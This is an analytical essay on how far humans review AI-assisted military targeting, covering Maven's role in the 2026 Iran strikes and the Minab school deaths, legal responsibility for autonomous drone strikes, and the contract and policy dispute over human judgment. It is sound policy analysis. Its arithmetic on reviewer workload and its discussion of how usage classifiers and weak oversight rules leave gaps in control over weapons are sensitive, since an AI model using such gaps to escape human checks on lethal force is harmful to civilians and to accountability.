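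If the officers are right, the check had a worse flaw than being short, because it confirmed only that the target was a man. If 10% of the names were wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. The check could catch only the errors that involved women or, perhaps, children. A male teacher who shared a militant's name would pass it even if it took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

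The army could also have taken longer over each check. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in 16 days. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews came from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue combined. More analysts would relieve the fatigue, but the pressure would remain as long as commanders demanded a certain number of targets.

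### The strikes on Iran

The United States used AI to speed up targeting on a much larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They had hit more than 5,500 by 11 March, and after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the rate of precision strikes was unprecedented in modern US history.

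Maven combined intelligence from many sources and recommended targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

That statement does not give the number of reviewers, which greatly affects the time available for each target. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people dividing the same targets among them would have about 14 minutes for each.

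| Reviewers on duty around the clock | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes a staff of 30. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, but the Army has been using AI to reduce such staffs. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working eight-hour shifts had to handle 1,000 targets a day, they would have less than ten minutes of staff time for each target, including all tasks besides the review.

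The arithmetic may also understate how much time officers had to review the first day's targets. The United States chose when to start the war, and buildings do not move, so officers could have reviewed many of those 1,000 targets weeks earlier. A lack of review time is a better explanation for mistakes about mobile launchers than for mistakes about buildings.

### The school in Minab

In the worst known mistake of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe primary school in the town of Minab on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher.

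The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The records had therefore been out of date for about ten years. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

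Accounts differ on how far the AI was to blame. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that a common kind of human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in the military's internal review. They said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, that some staff had trusted those recommendations too much, and that the specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site. Defense One argues that the military produced targets faster than it could verify them.

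These explanations are compatible. People made the original error, Maven passed it on quickly, and reviewers did not catch it. American forces made similar mistakes before they had such software, when people approved strikes at a human pace. Crootof (2026) cites the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

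Commanders say publicly that a person decides on every strike, and no public evidence shows that the software ordered or carried out the attack on the school. It is not known how long anyone looked at the school's file, what the file contained, or how often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations. Lawmakers told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October 2026. A human was probably in the loop for the Minab strike, but so far that explains almost nothing about why the approval failed.

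More time with the same file might not have helped. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and public sources showed a school. A reviewer might have stopped the strike in two minutes by comparing those images with the old ones, but could have studied the label "military facility" alone for an hour and still approved it. Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan had a similar problem, since the reports that reached him all supported the same conclusion.

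### Drop the approval or improve it

Some people conclude from such failures that armies should stop relying on approval of each strike. Carey, for example, would have humans make their decisions in advance, when they set the programs and maps. The Cipher Brief suggests that it may sometimes be more ethical to admit that humans can't keep pace. Requiring an approval that nobody can perform properly does cause harm beyond the delay, because it reassures commanders and the public that someone has checked.

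That argument is good for missile defence and mass drone raids, but much weaker for a strike like the one on Minab. An autonomous missile using the same database would have hit the same school, and an officer drawing a map from the same records would have marked the school as part of a military base. Removing the reviewer would have left the error in place and removed a chance for someone to look at a recent photograph.

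Whether reviewers can keep up also depends on commanders, who decide how many targets to attack in a day and how many people to assign to checking them. Sometimes commanders have a strong reason to go fast, such as destroying an enemy's missiles before launch, and then they would need more reviewers or an earlier review to keep the same standard. Attacks on fixed targets, such as buildings, can usually wait another hour for review.

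Armies could also give more review time to the targets that most need it. Suppose that of 1,000 targets, 900 are radars, launchers and similar equipment on isolated sites, and 100 are near homes, schools or hospitals. Giving five minutes to each isolated target and an hour to each of the others takes 175 hours, or about 22 people working one eight-hour shift. The hard part is sorting the targets correctly, since anyone relying on the old records would have put the school with the military sites. Reviewers would have to do some check of how the sites are currently used before sorting them.

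For Ukraine, where a system called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, The Cipher Brief proposes capping the number of priority alerts each person receives, having the software attach its reasons and confidence to each recommendation, and treating approval rates near 100% under a heavy load as a warning. Approval rates are useful as a warning only if the army knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Reviewers who approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations have let through at least 90 mistakes if 100 of the recommendations are wrong, but they might have done excellent work if only one is. An army could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue, outside the chain that releases weapons, and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way.

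These measures take time and staff, and some targets will escape while an officer looks at photographs. Software can do part of the checking. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want targets compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps, and any conflict sent to a person. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether that helps depends on the data the verifying system uses. If it relies on the same outdated record as the first system, it will repeat the error and wrongly confirm the school as a target to the officer.

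## Who answers for a strike made under an old or broad instruction

Someone should have to answer for a strike that kills the wrong people, whether a person approved it seconds before or gave a general order that morning. Defenders of early and general orders say the commander stays responsible. In 2019 the governments at the UN talks agreed on a similar principle, that humans must retain responsibility for these weapons because nobody can hold a machine to account. The principle doesn't establish which human is responsible, or what would have to be proved in court.

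"Responsible" can mean at least four things in this debate.

| Who answers | What someone has to prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke a rule of international law | A duty to stop, to promise not to repeat the breach and to compensate |
| The commander or operator, for their own war crime | They made an unlawful attack with the required intent or knowledge | Prison |
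| A superior, for the war crimes of subordinates | People under the superior's effective control committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
| The commander or operator, under military discipline | They broke a rule or order, or did not take due care | A reprimand, loss of command or, in some countries, a trial |

Suppose that at noon a commander gives a written order for eight drones to attack vehicles in a stretch of farmland until three o'clock. According to a recent report, some civilians use the roads there. The commander means enemy vehicles, and expects the software to spare the rest. The drones have no radio link after launch. At 2:40 they strike a marked ambulance, killing the driver and a patient.

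### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, at least in principle, because international law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the country's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act. The state also remains responsible if the order was vague or was given three hours before the strike.

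It is harder to show that the state broke a rule. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but the specific rule the state is accused of breaking might (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2022). Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether an army violates the ban on attacking civilians if it hits them by mistake. The United States has argued that harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction caused them. On the American view, the state might escape responsibility if a faulty sensor made the ambulance look like an armoured car.

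A claim against the state could also concern the order itself. The word "vehicles" in the order covers civilian traffic, so the attack may have been indiscriminate from the start. The commander may also have failed to take feasible precautions by relying on one report for three hours. A broader order or an older report would strengthen these arguments.

Enforcement is the main weakness. Another state usually has to bring the claim, and no international court has automatic jurisdiction over every country. Governments sometimes pay victims' families voluntarily, without admitting they broke the law.

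### The commander's own crime

To convict the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as an unlawful attack. Bo and colleagues compare the different thresholds in two treaties. Additional Protocol I covers attacks made "wilfully", which the Red Cross and international tribunals interpret as including recklessness, or knowing of the risk and accepting it. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and many scholars think this excludes recklessness. A commander who does not want to hit civilians would then be guilty only if aware that hitting them "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Ordinary carelessness isn't enough under either treaty. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although it can be evidence of intent.

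A commander can be responsible for a strike without knowing exactly who will die. An officer who shells a crowded market knows that the victims are civilians, even without knowing their names. But a commander who relies on software knows only what it is supposed to attack and, at best, how often it makes mistakes.

Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour cross the farmland, and the software wrongly attacks one in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance that the drones hit at least one civilian vehicle in three hours is

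$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

With these invented figures, the chance would be about 2% for a ten-minute search and about 25% for a three-hour one. Even an event with a 25% chance is far from one that will happen in the ordinary course of events. The search would have to last about 30 hours for the chance to reach 95%. The commander might therefore be guilty under Protocol I but probably not under the Rome Statute.

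If the army gave the same order on 100 days, though, it should expect to hit civilian vehicles on about 26 of those days. The army can be practically certain that its drones will hit civilians even though no single commander is certain of this, which is a good reason not to rely only on prosecuting individuals.

A vague order can also help the prosecutor. If the software could not recognise civilian vehicles and the commander knew it, an order to attack "vehicles" on a road with 30 civilian cars would make civilian deaths practically certain. A commander who relied on a good but imperfect filter would be harder to prosecute.

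A real strike raises the same problem. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia to attack propane tanks, which its software had been trained to identify. It missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

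Probably nobody intended to kill civilians, but choosing petrol stations as a category of target may itself be a crime. The Rome Statute also prohibits intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object, whether or not anyone dies. If the petrol station was civilian and the operators knew it, a prosecutor would not need to prove that they intended to kill anyone. If it was supplying the Ukrainian army, it may have been a lawful target, and the prosecutor would have to show that the attackers expected clearly excessive civilian harm.

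Prosecuting the engineers would be harder still. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable for assisting only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and engineers often finish their work before anyone has planned the attack.

### Why a drone is a poor subordinate

The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors answer for war crimes committed by people under them, but not for everything else that goes wrong under their command. People who say that the commander stays responsible may be thinking of this doctrine, which looks promising because "should have known" is easier to prove than intent.

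Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that superior responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons. The doctrine requires effective control, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish crimes. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court listed the power to discipline, promote and remove people among the signs of such control. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander has similar control over an autonomous weapon because the commander can withdraw it, replace it or restrict where it operates. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, and that doesn't make a howitzer a subordinate. Superiors also have a duty to punish offenders, and a commander can't punish a drone or send it for trial.

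The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, but a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough for the machine to carry out the forbidden act. They compare the machine to a soldier who is excused because of diminished mental capacity, but whose superior may still be responsible. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, whereas no machine can form criminal intent.

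The doctrine fits even less well after a long delay. Bo and colleagues quote Buchan and Tsagourias as linking effective control to "constant and real-time monitoring" and the ability to abort. The eight drones in the example allow neither. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) considers it nearly impossible to prove effective control over a system that needs no human input once activated. A fast system may give the commander no warning before it causes harm, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes, so it may also be hard to prove that the commander "should have known."

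In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They focus mainly on software that recommends targets to people, and would extend liability to developers and procurement officers as well as commanders. In the ambulance case, their approach might let a court convict the commander for failing to foresee what the drones would do.

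That would fill much of the gap, but it would turn a rule about failing to control criminals into one about failing to predict a machine's mistakes. Under the Rome Statute, judges also may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would argue that calling a drone a subordinate does much the same. Spadaro's interpretation fits the current law better. If governments want to imprison commanders for this kind of negligence, they should probably write a new offence.

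The existing doctrine of command responsibility still applies between a human superior and a human subordinate. Suppose a colonel knows that a subordinate commander is deliberately sending drones after civilian traffic, and does nothing. The colonel can be guilty, but only because the commander has committed a crime. If the commander was careless, there is no subordinate's war crime for the colonel to answer for. The difficulty of proving the commander's intent therefore also protects everyone further up the chain.

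### Military discipline

Armies can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. American military law, for example, defines simple negligence as "the absence of due care". Giving a long or vague order is easiest to punish when the order breaks a specific rule. If the drones' manual limits searches to an hour, the three-hour order violates it. Bo and colleagues add that ignoring a manual's limits could help prove intent or knowledge in a criminal trial.

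Without such a limit, a disciplinary board has to decide what a careful officer would have done, with few past cases to guide it. Live approval can have the same problem. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended. It argues that published Australian doctrine does not set out the standard for judging that decision.

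People seldom go to prison for mistaken strikes, even when humans approved them. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that they had not known they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Early orders could make even discipline less likely, because there may be nobody who looked at the target and should have noticed the mistake.

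### Changing one fact at a time

If the commander spoke the order and nobody recorded it, the claim against the state loses some evidence, but the state's forces still launched the drones. The criminal case against the commander becomes much weaker, because the prosecutor has to prove which words the commander used. The commander may insist on having said "military vehicles", while the software produced a task for "any vehicle". The missing recording could also hurt a commander who did exclude ambulances but cannot show it. A case against the colonel gets weaker too, because it depends on the commander's guilt. Discipline is the exception, because if army rules require a recording, failing to make one is itself an offence and is easy to prove.

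Suppose instead that the army kept the order but intelligence staff had wrongly classed the farmland as empty. A commander who had good reason to trust them did not intend to hit civilians and probably was not reckless. Bo and colleagues say people who use these weapons may assume that others did the earlier work in good faith. A careless analyst might face discipline, but not a war crimes trial.

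The knowledge may also be split between people. The analyst knows that the photograph is a week old and the commander knows that drones will hunt there, but neither knows what the other knows. Together they have enough information to see the danger, yet neither has a guilty mind, so no superior can be liable either. A claim against the state suits this case better because it can cover their combined conduct. The state could still defend itself by showing that nobody could feasibly have got a newer photograph.

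Finally, suppose **a recall link existed and nobody used it**. An operator who watched the drones turn towards the ambulance and had two minutes to stop them knew what was about to happen. Attackers must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so the state would have little defence, and the operator could expect at least discipline. It is less clear that doing nothing would be a war crime. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to act, but the countries that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. If the operator did commit a crime, the usual rules of command responsibility would apply, because the commander would have a human subordinate.

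If the commander had assigned nobody to watch the link, it would be much harder to prove that anyone knew about the ambulance. The commander could still face discipline for leaving the link unattended, but not if the army had left out the link altogether. Armies therefore have an incentive to leave it out, even though it could have saved the ambulance, because it also creates evidence against whoever failed to use it.

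### Whether records would help

The case for early orders is stronger when it rests on the commander's time to decide and a clear record, rather than only on the claim that the commander is responsible. A commander who spends half an hour on an order has time to think about ambulances, while an operator who approves a strike in five seconds is easy to identify but has decided very little. If the order is recorded, names whoever set each limit and expires at a fixed time, investigators can see who decided what, and a strike at 3:10 under an order that ended at 3:00 is plainly unauthorised. Carey's maps, for example, could name the person who approved each cell. Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that automatic recording might even improve accountability.

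For the ambulance case, investigators would need at least:

- the order in the commander's own words, the task that the software made from it, and the version that the commander confirmed;
- the names of the people who set the target type, area, duration and number of strikes, and of whoever assessed the area;
- the information each of them had, with its source and date;
- the software version and confidence threshold, including any changes in flight;
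- what each drone detected, how it classified the ambulance, and when;
- whether a link was working, who was monitoring it, and any attempt to recall the drones.

Spoken orders can produce such a record. The article on The Cove proposes that the operator read out the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. An army could use a similar routine before releasing drones, with the commander repeating the area, targets and expiry time.

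Records made before launch are easy to keep, but those made in flight may be destroyed with the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions no one can verify what the drones saw, even afterwards. Drones could copy their records to one another or transmit them when the jamming eases, but neither method is reliable. Aircraft that return to base are easier to investigate. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes Shield AI's Hivemind, software for uncrewed American jets that keeps auditable logs.

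What investigators need also depends on how a group of drones reaches a decision. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) describes three arrangements. If every drone has to meet its own threshold before the group attacks, investigators can check each drone's log. If the mission succeeds when enough drones get through, investigators have to reconstruct what the whole group did. If one drone leads and the others follow, the leader's log matters most, because a mistake it makes about the ambulance can spread to all eight drones.

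The article argues that before the drones fly, their designers have already determined where human judgment enters, so lawyers should examine this when they review the weapon. That is sensible, although in all three arrangements someone also decides to release the drones. Investigators can always examine that decision, but they won't find a human judgment about the ambulance in any log if nobody made one.

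A log can also accurately record false information. The same article warns that an enemy could corrupt what a swarm detects over several weeks, leaving records that look orderly. Armies would therefore need to protect and check the incoming data as well as the log. They also usually investigate themselves and do not have to publish the results, so a log is more useful if the unit cannot alter it and someone outside the unit holds a copy.

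Good records would help most with discipline, which often depends on who did what and whether they followed the rules, and less with proving a war crime. Complete records would rightly clear a careful commander who released well-tested drones if they showed that nobody could have foreseen the error. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" for such cases, which would make the state, rather than an individual, answer for the harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable. Either change could give the ambulance driver's family someone to claim against, but neither would make the commander answer for the strike.

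## Whether contracts, Pentagon policy or Congress should set the requirement

An army can most easily punish a commander for a vague or outdated order if a specific rule forbids such orders. The United States has no general rule on how old or broad an order to an autonomous weapon may be. In 2026 there was a public dispute over who should write the rules for these weapons. AI companies tried to put limits in their contracts, the White House told the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, and senators added requirements to the annual defence bill.

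| Instrument | Who it binds | Who can change it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The department and one supplier | Both parties together, though the department can also switch suppliers | The supplier can object, sue or stop supplying |
| Directive | People in the department | The department's leaders | Superiors can discipline whoever broke it |
| Statute | The department and the president | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress can hold hearings or withhold money |

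A contract also covers only a company's product, not the whole weapon. If a drone swarm uses one company's model to interpret orders and another's software to recognise targets, the limits in the first company's contract don't apply to the targeting software.

### The January memo

The dispute over contracts began with an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The memo (Department of War, 2026) uses the Defense Department's second name, adopted in September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). In it, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

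A contract that permits "any lawful use" allows strikes that no person has individually approved, because the law of armed conflict does not require a person to approve each one. A supplier that agrees to this wording accepts early and general orders wherever the law allows them.

Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The public text does not support this, since it mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement. Later events also count against the claim. In June a department official cited the directive as current policy, and the president ordered an update to it, which would have been odd if Hegseth had already dropped its main standard. But the memo has a classified annex, so the public text can't completely rule the claim out.

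Human Rights Watch had better grounds to worry about what the memo made possible. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The directive is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive it for a particular weapon. The memo also tells the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the new strategy, and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is no public evidence that the board has waived the human-judgment requirement.

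### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended the weapons exclusion on the grounds that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" and that, without proper oversight, they could not exercise the critical judgment that trained troops do.

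Neither reason is an objection to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei thought they might "prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. A limit based on reliability should loosen as the technology improves, unlike one based on the view that only a person can understand what it means to kill.

The exclusion was also imprecise about when a human must be involved. Amodei used the term fully autonomous weapons to mean ones in which software both chooses the targets and attacks them, with humans "out of the loop entirely". Someone could argue that an officer who sends a swarm to search a valley is in the loop at the start, so humans are not entirely out of it. Anthropic had bid for work on a drone swarm on the understanding that a person could monitor and stop it.

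The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). He said it only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", which he called a "simple, common-sense request". Anthropic's exclusion of those uses would have restricted the department little if it had no such plans, but within weeks it was asking companies, through its Swarm Forge project, for drones that could find and attack targets autonomously from end to end. The better explanation is that officials objected to a supplier having any say.

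One hypothetical illustrates the objection. A defence official told reporters that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to allow the use of Claude for missile defence.

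Whoever is right, missile defence is the easiest case for acting without approval of each shot, so it is a poor guide to rules for drones that hunt vehicles. It does show the danger of a vague contract exclusion, which a commander might have to phone the company about during an attack. If the exclusion is clear, the commander can plan around it months ahead, perhaps by buying different software.

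Anthropic said the department's final wording made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei said these threats contradicted each other because the first implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, and the department quickly signed a deal with OpenAI.

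Anthropic's two parallel lawsuits against the government were still under way in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. They concern the government's power to punish a supplier. Even if Anthropic won both completely, the rulings would not establish when an officer should approve a strike, or require the Pentagon to accept the exclusion in a new contract.

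### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction therefore depends on what law, regulation and the department's own policy require.

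| What department policy requires | What the clause would then forbid |
|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Using the model to direct a weapon at a target nobody has approved |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment, as now | Using the model without whatever judgment officials consider appropriate, which may be a single order at launch |
| No human role | Nothing, unless a law or regulation requires one |

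In the last case, the department would have promised OpenAI to follow a rule that doesn't exist. Even now, it is debatable whether policy "requires human control", because the directive calls for human *judgment* and American officials have long avoided the word "control".

Under the clause, violating a policy that requires a human role would also breach the contract, giving OpenAI grounds to object. But the company would first have to learn of the violation, and the weapons review process is mostly secret. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive.

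OpenAI maintains that its Pentagon contract locks in today's laws on autonomous weapons. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that this appears to be wrong, citing the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the main treatise on American contract law. The contract's sentence on human control supports their view because it gives no date and most naturally refers to whatever policy requires when the department uses the system. A contract could avoid the problem by stating a requirement in full, for example that a person must approve each target within ten minutes of the strike. The department would then have to get OpenAI's agreement to change the requirement or find another supplier.

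OpenAI's technical limits may matter more. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and does not put them on "edge devices", meaning computers out in the field, such as one aboard a drone. A drone that has lost its link therefore cannot use the model to pick a target. But a model in a data centre could still send targets to drones that have a link. To prevent that, OpenAI relies partly on classifiers, programs it runs and updates itself to check how the model is being used.

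Those classifiers may conflict with newer government policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A classifier that only reports misuse is probably acceptable, but one that blocks a request might not be unless the government had approved it.

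NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency still uses an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, under such an exception.

These rules leave suppliers with little power to impose limits on autonomous weapons. Officials told reporters in February that the other leading AI companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, so the Pentagon had alternatives. NSPM-11 also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, which they can run themselves. The developer of such a model usually can't switch it off or see how the military uses it.

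### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon had published no revision by early December, so the public text is still the version of 25 January 2023.

The reason for the delay is unclear. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Maven project, told Breaking Defense in June that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Officials may have chosen the overhaul, may just be late, or may have finished a revision without releasing it. In the last case, officers would have to follow a rule that the public and most suppliers cannot read.

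NSPM-11 gives little indication of what the revision will require of humans. Its only mention of human oversight is a claim that America's competitors neglect it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) highlights clear lines of accountability under the chain of command, but the memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties and does not discuss who is responsible for a strike.

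The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action "as needed". If this requirement applies to each weapon in flight, a drone with no radio link doesn't meet it, and the memorandum is stricter than the current directive. If it applies to a type of weapon over time, the army can comply by studying one day's strikes and correcting the software before the next day's. The second reading is more likely, because the memorandum mainly aims to speed up adoption, and the first reading would rule out many of the weapons the Pentagon wants most.

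The Pentagon has publicly described more human control than its written policy requires. The official who told NOTUS in June that a human operator "has always been in the loop" attributed that position to the directive, but the directive allows weapons that need no operator after activation. The official's statement does not bind commanders unless the revision makes it a requirement. The effect of that requirement would depend on how the revision defined the loop. Requiring an operator to approve each strike would prohibit weapons that the department can now approve, while requiring only an order at the start of the mission would change little.

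### What Congress drafted

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 appeared. He worried that hasty changes would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trick an American weapon into causing such an incident. He was also concerned that the host country could then close its bases or airspace to American forces. The letter asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

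None of the six questions in Gallego's letter was about when a human must decide. He wanted answers by 26 June, and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter. A single senator usually can't compel a reply, which is one reason to put a requirement into law.

Several Democrats introduced bills in the same weeks. The Arms Control Association lists proposals by Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and Chris Coons with Jack Reed. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, but left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

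The committee's draft repeats the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It requires weapons to:

- allow human supervision and give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- include a way to intervene or end the operation;
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control;
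- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators work out what a drone detected and why it attacked. The testing is less certain to work as intended, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

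*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would keep humans involved in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It would do so only in a weak sense, because a commander who orders twenty drones to search a valley can accept ultimate responsibility for everything they hit without seeing any of the targets. NOTUS also found that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve.

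The rules on supervision and manual control could restrict the army more than the phrase about responsibility does. Read strictly, they would prevent it from using a drone that nobody can reach after launch. But a weapon whose radio works only when the enemy isn't jamming it could still "allow" supervision, and a timer might count as a way to end the operation. The manual control rule is harder to satisfy this way, because a timer cannot steer a drone away from an ambulance. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide whether the fail-safe must work under jamming.

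Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would instead have to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. This version was less specific and left more to the department, so Congress would require a rule without deciding its contents.

| Text | Human role | What it implies about timing |
|---|---|---|
| January memo | None mentioned | Nothing |
| Anthropic's exclusion | A human not "entirely" out of the loop | An early order might be enough |
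| OpenAI's clause | Whatever law or policy requires | Depends on the law or policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Depends on the situation |
| NSPM-11 | Ability to monitor and correct systems | Possibly during a mission, more likely between missions |
| Senate committee's draft | Appropriate judgment, supervision and a way to intervene | Possibly during the attack |
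| House committee's draft | Left to a revised directive | Nothing |

None of these texts states how long before a strike a person may decide, or whether the decision can be spoken. The Senate committee's draft comes closest to requiring live involvement, but its requirement applies to the weapon's design, and it does not require anyone to approve a target.

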